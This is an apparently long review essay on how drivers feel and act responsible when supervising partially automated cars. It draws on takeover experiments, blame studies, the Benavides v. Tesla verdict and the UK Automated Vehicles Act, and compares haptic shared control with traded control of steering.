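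Bazilinskyy and colleagues interpret this watchfulness as a continuing sense of responsibility. That's plausible, but they did not measure the feeling separately, and they used a language model to find the themes and choose the quotations. People who assess drivers for a living may also be unusually conscious of their duties, particularly when a researcher has asked them to think aloud.

When participants received a takeover request, however, they usually pressed the buttons at once and looked for the reason afterwards. One agreed that it had been a startle reaction. Drivers who act before they know what is wrong can't be responding to the thought that a particular person might get hurt. A general sense of duty may still have made participants quick to obey the alarm, but when the automation fails silently, there is no alarm to obey.

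### When unexpected behaviour still feels safe

If drivers step in because the car isn't doing what they would do, they may not need to feel fear first. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this from the interviews with Tesla owners who used Autopilot and FSD Beta. The researchers searched 99 transcripts for words about driving, such as "brake", followed closely by words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver had felt about it. The counts below are their totals across accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

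| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

All 37 instances that felt unsafe involved a mismatch between the car and the driver. This is partly a result of the method, because people explaining why they felt unsafe will nearly always mention something the car did wrong. The search would also have missed drivers who called a manoeuvre "scary" but used none of the search terms. The numbers are counts of remarks rather than drivers, and they don't show how often mismatches happen on the road.

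The 13 mismatches that felt safe are more informative. Some were trivial. One driver noticed that the car kept its turn signal on throughout a lane change, unlike many human drivers, and another was impressed when the car picked a lane that only later turned out to be faster. But two drivers felt safe despite braking they didn't like, because they could override it immediately. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. The other would brake manually if the car approached a stop sign too fast, but had never felt unsafe using the system.

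This second driver steps in without being afraid. A mismatch alone can be enough to make a driver intervene, but fear may also require some doubt about being able to correct it. A driver with a foot ready on the pedal probably also feels responsible for using it, but Suryana and colleagues studied safety and trust here and did not test that.

### Difficult conditions and the wish for control

Difficult conditions do not always make people less willing to give control to the car. Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023), in *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, gave 68 people this choice in a virtual-reality simulator with Level 3 automation. Participants handed over control in 129 of 172 runs, each lasting about five minutes. They did so in 78% of runs at night and 73% by day, and in 73% of runs in rain and 79% in clear weather. Multitasking made the largest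 difference. Participants handed over control in 82% of runs when they had a virtual newspaper to read or a phone game to play, and in 68% when they did not.

Ansar and colleagues conclude that people hand over control when driving demands more concentration, as it does at night. But in their counts for the individual scenarios, which differ by a few runs from the percentages above, night driving made a difference only when people also had a second task.

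| | No second task | Second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 28 of 41 (68%) | 33 of 45 (73%) |
| Night | 28 of 43 (65%) | 40 of 43 (93%) |

Without a second task, participants were about equally willing to hand over control by day and by night. They seem to have wanted help when they had to do a second task while driving in the dark. Many participants did several runs, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 172 separate people.

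Night and rain make driving harder without making a collision imminent, so these results don't contradict the finding that drivers take over more when the headway is short. Handing over control also frees the driver from supervising at Level 3 but not at Level 2, and in later interviews many Level 2 drivers said they preferred to drive difficult stretches themselves.

### When drivers give responsibility as their reason

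For *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 35 American drivers about when and why they switched their systems off. All had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together for more than six months. Responsibility was one of nine themes in their answers, which also included distrust, the sense of control and road users.

Some drivers were thinking of the law. One said that "if the robot makes a mistake, it's your fault." Others were thinking of their conscience. One imagined the car hitting a child while their own hands were busy with something else. Several worried particularly about hitting people, such as construction workers. Many did not trust the car, for instance, to notice how fast children can run into the street.

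Responsibility and distrust are hard to separate in most of these answers, but one driver thought the car could see more than they could and was still extra cautious because a crash would be their fault. In terms of the formula, p was low and L was high. This is the clearest sign in the interviews that responsibility can make drivers want control even when they think the car is competent.

Drivers also gave reasons for taking over that involved no danger. One took over when running late, because the car drove too conservatively. Another was embarrassed that people nearby would think the car's driving was their own. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios don't report how many drivers gave each reason, so we can't tell how common responsibility was. They didn't mention responsibility in their published questions, but they did ask about school zones and construction areas, which would make almost anyone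 think of children and workers.

Most of these drivers described deciding in advance to switch the system off before a school zone or never to use it in the city. Responsibility may therefore have much of its effect minutes before any hazard appears. If so, drivers who feel strongly responsible will often be steering by hand when danger arises, and the emergencies that happen with the automation on will disproportionately be ones that nobody anticipated.

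Expected blame can also make people hold back. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, gave 500 students in South Korea a dilemma about a Level 3 car approaching a fork where one road led off a cliff and the other into a group of pedestrians. When the car was going to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% of the students said they would take over, compared with 59.4% when it was going to sacrifice the pedestrians.

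Even that second figure overstates how many were willing to rescue the pedestrians, because it includes some students who took over only to steer the same way as the car. The published percentages imply that about 191 of the 500 (38%) would have taken over to save the pedestrians at the cost of their own lives. Among the students who agreed with the car's choice, 77.4% still wanted to steer themselves when they would die, compared with 34.3% when the pedestrians would die.

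Ju and Kim explain this reluctance by self-preservation and by a wish to leave responsibility with the car. The second explanation makes sense at Level 3, where it may be unclear who is responsible for a crash during a handover. A Level 2 driver is responsible whether they act or not, though letting the car hit somebody might still feel less terrible than steering into them. Ju and Kim asked about imaginary choices with no good outcome, and always asked about the driver's death first. Braking for a motorcyclist requires almost no sacrifice from the driver, so the reluctance should matter much less there, though it could matter when the only escape is to swerve towards somebody else.

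### Which comes first

Feeling responsible could make drivers step in, or the feeling could come from stepping in. Danger could also cause both separately, without the feeling contributing to the action. Only George and colleagues, in the Delft experiment, measured both interventions and felt responsibility. They asked for the ratings after each trial, so the ratings can't show whether drivers already felt responsible before turning the wheel.

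George and colleagues' results don't clearly support either of the first two possibilities. Both predict higher ratings in trials with more takeovers, which the researchers did not find. But most ratings were already high, so they could easily have missed a modest link.

Comparing the two steering modes is a somewhat better test of whether intervening makes drivers feel responsible, because every driver used both modes in random order. Drivers took over far more often in haptic shared control than in traded control, yet felt no more responsible. This counts against the idea that each additional intervention increases the feeling. A single rescue might still be enough to produce it, since drivers had to make one in either mode. The modes also differed in how the wheel felt and in what counted as a takeover.

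In haptic shared control, George and colleagues found that higher responsibility ratings went with slower reactions. If feeling responsible made drivers act sooner, the ratings should go with faster reactions. This was one of the exploratory links that could be due to chance. If it's real, it fits better with the feeling coming afterwards, when the driver realises how late they reacted.

The link from danger to action has the best support. The drivers studied by Becker and colleagues took over more often at short headways, and those studied by Roche and colleagues noticed when a situation was more critical. There is much less evidence that danger makes drivers feel responsible, and it comes chiefly from one Delft driver's remark about overtaking. Perceived danger may cause both, but researchers have properly tested only whether it leads drivers to act.

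The interviews give the most support to the idea that feeling responsible makes drivers step in. People don't always know why they acted, though, and "I felt responsible" is a more flattering explanation than "I was scared" or "I was in a hurry". Still, it is unlikely that all those drivers are wrong about why they switch the system off near schools, because they make that decision calmly and repeatedly.

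All three explanations may be partly right, at different times. A sense of responsibility could determine whether drivers use the automation on a given road and how closely they watch it. In an emergency, alarm or a mismatch with what they expected could be enough to make them brake. Afterwards, having just avoided hitting somebody, they could feel strongly responsible for what happened. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that danger makes drivers feel responsible and this feeling makes them act. If the guess is right, some drivers who report feeling more responsible in danger are remembering how they felt once the danger had passed.

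## Feeling responsible, being able to act and being blamed

If danger makes drivers feel responsible again, the feeling can help only while there is still time to stop or swerve. No study appears to have measured when the feeling returns, but researchers have timed drivers' reactions, which often come too late even when drivers are looking straight at the hazard.

### What a second costs at 50 km/h

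A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose a broken-down van is standing in the lane and the automation hasn't detected it. The driver looks up when the van is 50 metres away, which leaves

50 m ÷ 13.9 m/s = 3.6 seconds.

If the driver brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start braking within 36.2 metres, or 2.6 seconds, of looking up. The times for the first four steps below are invented but plausible.

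| Step | Time | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the van | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| Understanding that the car won't brake | 1.0 s | 13.9 m |
| Deciding to brake | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
| Moving the foot to the pedal | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| Braking to a stop | 2.0 s | 13.8 m |
| Total | 4.3 s | 45.7 m |

The car stops about 4 metres short of the van. If the driver waits one second longer to see whether the car will brake, it hits the van at about 42 km/h.

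A driver whose sense of responsibility had faded would probably regain it during the second step, when they realise the car isn't going to brake. In the table, that happens 1.5 seconds after the driver looks up, which is early enough. If the driver waits the extra second, it happens when the van is 15 metres away, and braking can then only make the crash less severe. The driver might still be able to swerve if the next lane is clear.

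Automation probably delays understanding a hazard more than any other step in responding to it. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared drivers who steered themselves with drivers who supervised the automation. The supervising drivers showed little sign of looking at hazards later, but they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and with less time to collision.

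*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) reports a simulator study in which partial automation malfunctioned before a bend. The upper limit for drivers' steering reaction time was 1.74 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres. The study concluded that people are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to spot a fault by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. Drivers have to make this comparison when the automation fails without warning.

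### Errors that drivers don't notice

The driver in the example looks up, but most people in a test described in DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) did not do so in time. DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, and TU Dresden put 49 people in a car on a test track and led them to believe that it was driving itself at Level 3, but a safety driver behind a partition was steering with a joystick. Participants read or answered emails, as Level 3 allows. After several uneventful laps, they received a takeover request, which for some was a false alarm. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

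None of the participants took over both safely and in time. Six (12%) took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. DEKRA doesn't account for the other three. Danger can't make drivers feel responsible if they don't know about it, and most participants noticed the drift very late or never, which is partly why it had little effect on their heart-rate variability.

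Participants did much better with a clear takeover request, but they still needed 5.1 seconds on average to get their hands on the wheel. A car at 50 km/h covers 71 metres in that time, so a request issued 50 metres before the van would have come too late.

These participants were allowed to look away, so their failure rate doesn't apply to Level 2. An earlier test by the same institutions, described in TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), was closer to Level 2 conditions. It put 36 people in a simulated automated car. Some had a task on a tablet, while the others only had to monitor the car and intervene when they thought it necessary, which is roughly a Level 2 driver's job.

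The researchers staged three silent errors and counted a takeover as successful if the driver responded correctly before the possible collision point. Depending on the error, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed in the tablet group, and 24% to 61% failed in the group that was only monitoring. According to *Highly automated driving*, more than 60% of the monitoring group failed when the car drove over a stop line, and more than 30% failed when it drifted out of its lane, so the 24% figure must belong to the third error, a sudden swerve around an obstacle that wasn't there.

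Drivers handled the swerve best, although it probably gave them the least time to react. It was also the most obvious error, since the car abruptly did something wrong. At the stop line, the car kept going, and drivers had to realise that it was failing to stop. With so few participants, the ranking could be due to chance, but drivers in a Swedish experiment also had trouble with errors like the one at the stop line.

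### Drivers who watch and wait

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers would intervene for an obstacle they could plainly see. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the reactions of 76 of these drivers second by second. Each had supervised a Volvo XC90 on a test track for 30 minutes, at no more than 70 km/h. The car seemed to drive itself almost perfectly, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it.

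At the end, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres away. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver, who had about three seconds to act. The obstacle had been briefly visible earlier, from about 11 seconds away. All the drivers had instructions to supervise continuously, which gave objects in the lane as one example of when to intervene. Sixty of them had learned this in classroom training.

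Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

| Drivers | Number | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required to hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Not required to hold the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. A third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never started to steer, and none braked. The crash rate was almost the same whatever the type of obstacle, so the crashes weren't just cases of drivers choosing not to swerve for a bag.

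Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But those with high trust typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres. The high-trust drivers had noticed something unusual but did not yet think they had to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers let the obstacle loom larger before acting because they were waiting for the car to respond.

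An earlier analysis of these experiments found that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, despite what they had been told. A driver can therefore watch the road, hold the wheel and still crash if they don't expect to have to act. Nobody measured whether these drivers felt responsible. They may have felt responsible for supervising the car but believed they didn't need to do anything yet.

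Two details weaken the contrast between attention and expectation. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so they may have become watchful only at the end. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, when those who had crashed might have been looking for an explanation.

Pipkorn and colleagues' paper reanalyses the same drivers, so it isn't a replication. The closest thing to one is probably *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), in which 96 people used Level 2 automation in a modified 2015 Infiniti. Some of them encountered a slow vehicle that suddenly came into view ahead, and several didn't brake, relying on the adaptive cruise control to slow the car. This confirms that some drivers wait for the automation to act, but the Infiniti,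 unlike the Volvo, could respond to what was ahead.

Russell and colleagues also varied what drivers learned about the steering system beforehand, but this had no effect on how quickly they responded. Experiencing the surprise, however, made them more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road afterwards. The Munich drivers who had encountered announced limits also reacted faster to a silent failure, so drivers may learn more from experiencing the car's limits than from instructions.

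Two fatal crashes in 2024 resembled the Swedish test. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise at more than 70 mph. In each case, a vehicle ahead swerved around a stationary car, which the Ford hit moments later. The Ford recorded no braking or steering by the driver or its own systems. Neither crash isolates the effect of expectation, because the driver in San Antonio was distracted by the car's screen and the driver in Philadelphia was impaired and probably using a phone.

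### Attentive drivers who reacted in time

Drivers did much better in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, a test by Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW. Twenty people drove on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, with simulated hands-free Level 2 automation. A safety driver twice made the car drift towards the shoulder, once with a takeover request and once without. In the 18 drives with usable video, every driver steered back 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the drift began. They were significantly faster with the takeover request.

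The conditions favoured the drivers. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was in the way. The silent drift always came second, so every driver had already experienced a drift and had some reason to expect another. A drift is also a visible error, which may be easier to recognise than a failure to brake.

After the drive, eight of the 18 drivers said the system had been responsible for the driving. Seven of these eight were among the 11 who had never used partial automation. Yet all eight grabbed the wheel, as the others did, and Witt and colleagues conclude that drivers react instinctively to an immediate threat, whoever they think is responsible. The question was closer to assigned responsibility than to felt responsibility, but the result suggests that drivers don't need to accept responsibility to react quickly to an obvious error.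 In Delft, George and colleagues also found no sign that drivers who felt more responsible reacted sooner.

The interviews provide a little more evidence about quiet roads. Light traffic was among the reasons drivers gave for thinking that they weren't responsible or didn't need to watch the road all the time. Witt and colleagues don't say how many drivers mentioned it, or which of the two beliefs it supported.

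### Blaming drivers who could do little

Observers often blame a driver for a crash even when they recognise that the driver had little chance of preventing it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people online about a fictional driver called Robyn. In every version, the car drove itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to take over, and the car crashed.

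Each participant read one of five versions, which differed in what Robyn had been doing:

- paying full attention
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds
- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans

The daydream was meant to last for minutes, like the news reading, but the published description gives it only "a few seconds".

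On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to deal with the situation, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident. The three responsibility ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could have blamed the manufacturer heavily without blaming Robyn any less.

In the statistical model, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than Robyn, the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They understood that distraction made Robyn less aware and therefore less able to take over, but this didn't significantly reduce the blame. The model estimated that even a 50-point drop in ability would lower Robyn's responsibility by only 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants blamed Robyn somewhat more when distracted than when attentive, and the blame did not differ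 significantly between reading the news and mind wandering.

The participants were judging a short story. Their median age was 25, and most had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how hard it is to supervise automation for long periods. The few participants who mentioned such human limits unprompted assigned the driver less responsibility, so that information might have changed other people's answers. Because the car asked Robyn to take over, the results can't show how people would judge a failure without such a request.

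Studies of how people divide blame between the driver, the car and its manufacturer mostly agree that people blame the driver when the driver could have overridden the automation. Beckers and colleagues cite Awad and colleagues (2020), who found that people blamed the human more than the machine when both made mistakes. When the imagined car is fully autonomous and has no wheel or pedals, people shift the blame to the car or its manufacturer. Observers seem to care much more about whether the driver had the means to intervene than about whether the driver had the time or awareness to do so.

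### Is it fair to hold the driver fully responsible?

There is a good case for blaming drivers even when they can't react in time. They choose to switch the system on, and they know or should know that it can fail and that they have to supervise it. Many of the participants in Beckers and colleagues' study gave reasons like these. Even a driver who can do nothing in the last half second could have put the phone down a minute earlier. Similarly, a drunk driver's slow reactions are no excuse, because the driver chose to drink and then drive. If reduced ability to react reduced blame, a driver who read the news for five minutes would deserve less blame than one who looked away for a second.

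This argument works best when the driver chose to do whatever made them unable to act. It's weaker for a driver whose mind wandered, since monotonous supervision makes that likely and nobody chooses it. It's weaker still for some drivers in the Swedish experiment, who were holding the wheel and looking at the obstacle. They had been told to intervene, but they seem to have learned from half an hour of nearly perfect driving to expect that they wouldn't need to.

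Beckers and colleagues argue that if using automation reduces drivers' ability, some responsibility should shift to the manufacturer. This follows from the ordering rule described earlier, that nobody should have more responsibility than ability. But their argument is about how much blame a driver deserves after a crash, and it does not remove the duty to supervise. A driver could still have that duty in full while the manufacturer is also responsible for a design that makes it hard to fulfil.

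Holding the driver wholly responsible may also leave the cause of the crash unaddressed. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government. The experts thought that naming somebody as liable doesn't settle who is really responsible, so the underlying problem may persist.

### How courts and legislators divide responsibility

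In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

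CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case* reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, leaving 67% for the driver, McGee. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make drivers inattentive. It therefore held Tesla partly responsible for McGee's inattention. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

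Of the $243 million award, $42.6 million compensates the victims and $200 million is punitive damages, so the total is a poor guide to how the jury divided responsibility.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, the plaintiffs told that court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. On November 9, it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

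Some officials want to limit what manufacturers have to pay. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March. The request and the bill both appear in a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

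A driver can be prosecuted even if the manufacturer is liable for a share of the civil damages. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the NTSB found deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its automation, including its driver monitoring. Prosecutors nevertheless charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

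At higher levels of automation, some legislators have moved liability away from the person in the driving seat. Beckers and colleagues noted in 2022 that British commissions were recommending that users of automated vehicles not face sanctions when something goes wrong. Parliament largely adopted this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and a company is responsible instead.

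Level 2 cars can't qualify, because the Act covers only cars that can drive safely without anyone monitoring them. A Level 2 driver therefore remains liable even with only half a second to react, while the user of an authorised car is protected even if they were reading. That protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and they don't within the time allowed. In the German test, people who had been reading or answering emails needed about five seconds to get their hands on the wheel, and four made no attempt to take over.

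## Sharing the steering between driver and automation

When a driver steers away from a motorcyclist that the car hasn't detected, the automation can either keep pushing the steering wheel towards its own path or release the wheel. Designers decide this in advance, and their choice also determines how much the driver steers on a quiet road. The choice could therefore affect how responsible drivers feel in both situations, although most experiments have measured steering and comfort instead.

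Automation keeps pushing on the steering wheel in haptic shared control and lets go in traded control. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) recount in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

### One equation for both arrangements

The torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel is the sum of two parts:

wheel torque = driver's torque + α × automation's torque.

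Here α is an authority factor between 0 and 1. In haptic shared control, α stays above 0. In traded control, it switches between 1, when the automation steers, and 0, when the driver steers.

*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which uses haptic shared control to teach people to drive racing cars, adds the two torques in the same way. So does van Dintel's Delft master's thesis *Highly automated driving* (2019), which has no connection with the Dresden research of the same name. The thesis also describes how the wheel responds:

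wheel torque = Jθ″ + Bθ′ + Kθ,

where θ is the wheel's angle, θ′ its speed and θ″ its acceleration. J is the inertia of the steering column, B its damping and K its stiffness. Only the total torque matters here, so the car turns in the same way whether the force comes from the driver or the motor.

In the traded control George and colleagues tested, α fell to zero at the threshold of 0.2 newton metres. A second after the driver stopped pushing, it began to return to 1.

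### How hard the driver has to push

Suppose the motor pulls the wheel towards the automation's chosen angle with 0.1 N m for every degree of difference. The automation hasn't detected the motorcyclist, and its chosen angle is 10 degrees away from the one that would take the car safely past. If α is 1 and we ignore the wheel's own stiffness, the driver has to hold

1 × 0.1 N m per degree × 10 degrees = 1 N m.

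On a wheel 38 cm across, this means pushing the rim with about 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. That is easy enough, but the driver has to keep pushing for as long as the automation is wrong.

Halving α or the gain halves the effort, but it also halves the guidance on a quiet road.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver holds the wheel 10 degrees from the automation's angle | 1 N m | 0.5 N m |
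| Motor pulls back a wheel that has wandered by 2 degrees | 0.2 N m | 0.1 N m |

If the driver pushes less hard than this, the wheel settles between the automation's angle and the one the driver intended. With α at 1, a push of 0.6 N m holds the wheel 6 degrees from the automation's angle and 4 degrees short of the driver's. If the car then clips the motorcycle, the driver may feel that the car overpowered them, even though they contributed to the steering.

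In traded control with the Delft threshold of 0.2 N m, the driver reaches the threshold after steering only 2 degrees. The automation then stops steering, and the driver can steer the other 8 degrees without opposition from it.

The difficulty arises when the driver relaxes. At 50 km/h, a 4.5-metre car takes about 2.3 seconds to pass a 2-metre motorcycle travelling at 40 km/h. If the driver pushes for the first second and then relaxes, the automation, which hasn't detected the rider, starts steering again two seconds into the pass, while the car is still partly alongside the motorcycle.

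The torque needed to switch off the automation by steering also makes a large difference. In van Dintel's version of traded control, drivers had to apply more than 2 N m, ten times the threshold in Delft. With the invented gain, they would feel resistance for the first 20 degrees.

Real controllers can also avoid some of the trade-off in the table. Van Dintel's controller had separate settings for the torque that steers the car along its planned path, the torque that corrects errors, and the stiffness that resists the driver. A designer could therefore let the automation steer fully through a bend and still make it easy for the driver to override.

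### Feeling forced or disengaged

In haptic shared control, drivers may feel less responsible when the automation pushes hard, because the car's movement no longer seems like their own doing. The same may happen in traded control when the automation steers alone, because drivers then contribute no torque. The first explanation rests on one Delft driver's comment about being forced into moves, and the second on another's comment about being disengaged from the wheel.

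The Delft ratings don't clearly support the idea that drivers feel less responsible when the car forces them. Opposing forces were associated with lower responsibility ratings only in traded control, where the automation releases the wheel almost at once. If being forced made drivers feel less responsible, the association should be at least as strong in haptic shared control, where the automation keeps applying force.

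George and colleagues have better evidence for a different effect of opposing forces. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Of the links the researchers predicted between ratings and behaviour, the data confirmed only this one. The controller never adapted to anyone, so drivers evidently felt understood when it simply didn't oppose their steering, and they could feel this without feeling any more responsible.

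### The debate over sharing and trading

De Winter and colleagues based a paper on ten years of classroom debates. In it, Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer then looks for common ground.

Abbink argues that as long as the law holds drivers responsible when the automation fails, they should keep steering with it, because supervision alone leaves them poorly prepared to intervene. Drivers who share the steering can feel through the wheel what the automation is doing and learn its limits, and their hands are already in place when it fails. Once carmakers take responsibility while the automation is on, Abbink would prefer traded control.

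The most striking evidence for this is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed on the road, while all those using automation without it left it. But the automation stopped steering when it failed, so drivers did not have to steer against it. In Delft, it kept steering the wrong way, which is harder for a driver who shares the wheel to handle.

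De Winter replies that haptic shared control barely improves on driving by hand. In a 2017 simulator study, drivers on a narrow road stayed on average 7.4 cm from the lane's centre with it and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may offset some of the safety benefit. De Winter adds that conflicts with the driver are inevitable because no system can perfectly predict what a driver wants, and that drivers annoyed by them may switch the system off.

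De Winter's strongest argument concerns emergencies and uses Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator experiment on automated swerving. De Winter calculates the following numbers of collisions for hypothetical automation that swerves correctly in 990 of 1,000 emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 10.

| Arrangement | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
| --- | --- |
| Automation steers alone | 10 |
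| Haptic shared control, strong guidance | 55 |
| Haptic shared control, weak guidance | 228 |

If the automation is this reliable, drivers do more harm by interfering than good by correcting it. But the calculation counts only emergencies in which the automation acts, correctly or not. It leaves out cases like the undetected motorcyclist, in which the automation doesn't respond to the danger at all. De Winter concedes that when the automation in the experiment did nothing or steered wrongly, traded control led to more collisions than haptic shared control.

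In the experiment, the steering wheel was also disconnected when the automation steered alone, so drivers couldn't intervene. They shouldn't be responsible for those 10 collisions under the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority. De Winter's figures are a good argument for letting reliable automation handle some emergencies by itself, but they show little about how a driver should supervise automation that misses things.

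Petermeijer accepts parts of both arguments and thinks the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits structured roads where the car can give plenty of warning or bring itself to safety. Haptic shared control suits busier places where nobody can predict how much time a driver will have. In crowded city centres, the driver may have to switch off both. Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis and calls for tests of both arrangements with the same automation.

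A quiet highway would therefore suit traded control, though some drivers say they feel least responsible on quiet roads, where traded control gives them the least to do. This matters less if the car can bring itself to safety, but a Level 2 car relies on the driver even on an easy road, so Petermeijer's argument for trading control there doesn't fully apply.

Petermeijer also doubts that holding the wheel keeps drivers mentally engaged, because they may hold it while thinking about something else. Some evidence supports this doubt. De Winter counts Volvo's Pilot Assist as haptic shared control, yet some of the Volvo drivers filmed by Reagan and colleagues were doing other tasks for about a third of the time they used it. In the Swedish track test, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't.

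### Guidance during a takeover

Van Dintel compared the two arrangements in takeovers, using 30 drivers in a moving-base simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while drivers played Angry Birds on a touchscreen, then issued a takeover request 5 or 7 seconds before reaching a stationary vehicle. Each driver did ten takeovers in each arrangement. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) later published the comparison as an article, *SAE Level-3 Automation*.

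In traded control, the driver had full control as soon as they intervened, whereas in haptic shared control the automation kept guiding the wheel through the lane change. Reaction times didn't differ significantly, as expected, because the two arrangements differed only after the driver had reacted.

The guidance helped drivers follow a steadier path, move sideways less sharply and get off a collision course earlier, but it also led them to pass closer to the stationary vehicle.

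Van Dintel attributes this to the automation's planned lane change, which always took 4 seconds. In the 5-second takeovers, drivers reacted about 2 seconds after the request, which left only 3 seconds, so the guidance was still partway through the lane change when the car reached the obstacle. Drivers wanted to turn more sharply, and their steering forces opposed the automation's significantly more than in the 7-second takeovers. The automation took the obstacle into account and steered in the right direction, but too slowly.

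Drivers hit the stationary vehicle in four of 300 takeovers with traded control and one of 300 with haptic shared control. These collisions provide almost no evidence about the guidance, because they happened when drivers failed to react in time. A logging error gave drivers 5 seconds instead of 7 in 45 of the traded-control takeovers, and van Dintel reclassified those takeovers.

Drivers found the two arrangements about equally useful and satisfying. Van Dintel didn't measure how responsible the drivers felt, and unlike Level 2 drivers, they didn't have to watch the road before the request.

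### Who starts the handover

Whether guidance helps may depend on who decided the driver should take over. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, tested this with 16 drivers in Leeds. After five minutes of highly automated driving, either the car asked the driver to take over or the driver did so unprompted, after completing a set number of searches in an on-screen task. The driver then steered while the car kept controlling its speed.

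In some trials, the car kept guiding the steering strongly after the handover. Drivers who started the handover themselves used 46% more steering effort against this guidance than drivers responding to the car's request. With weak guidance or none, the difference was small and not significant. Maggi and colleagues suggest drivers may have assumed that whoever started the handover was in charge.

A Level 2 driver who spots a motorcyclist the car has not detected also starts the handover. This experiment suggests that the driver would then resist strong guidance more than after a takeover request. But the drivers in Leeds were told when to take over and faced no danger at that moment, so drivers might react differently in a real emergency.

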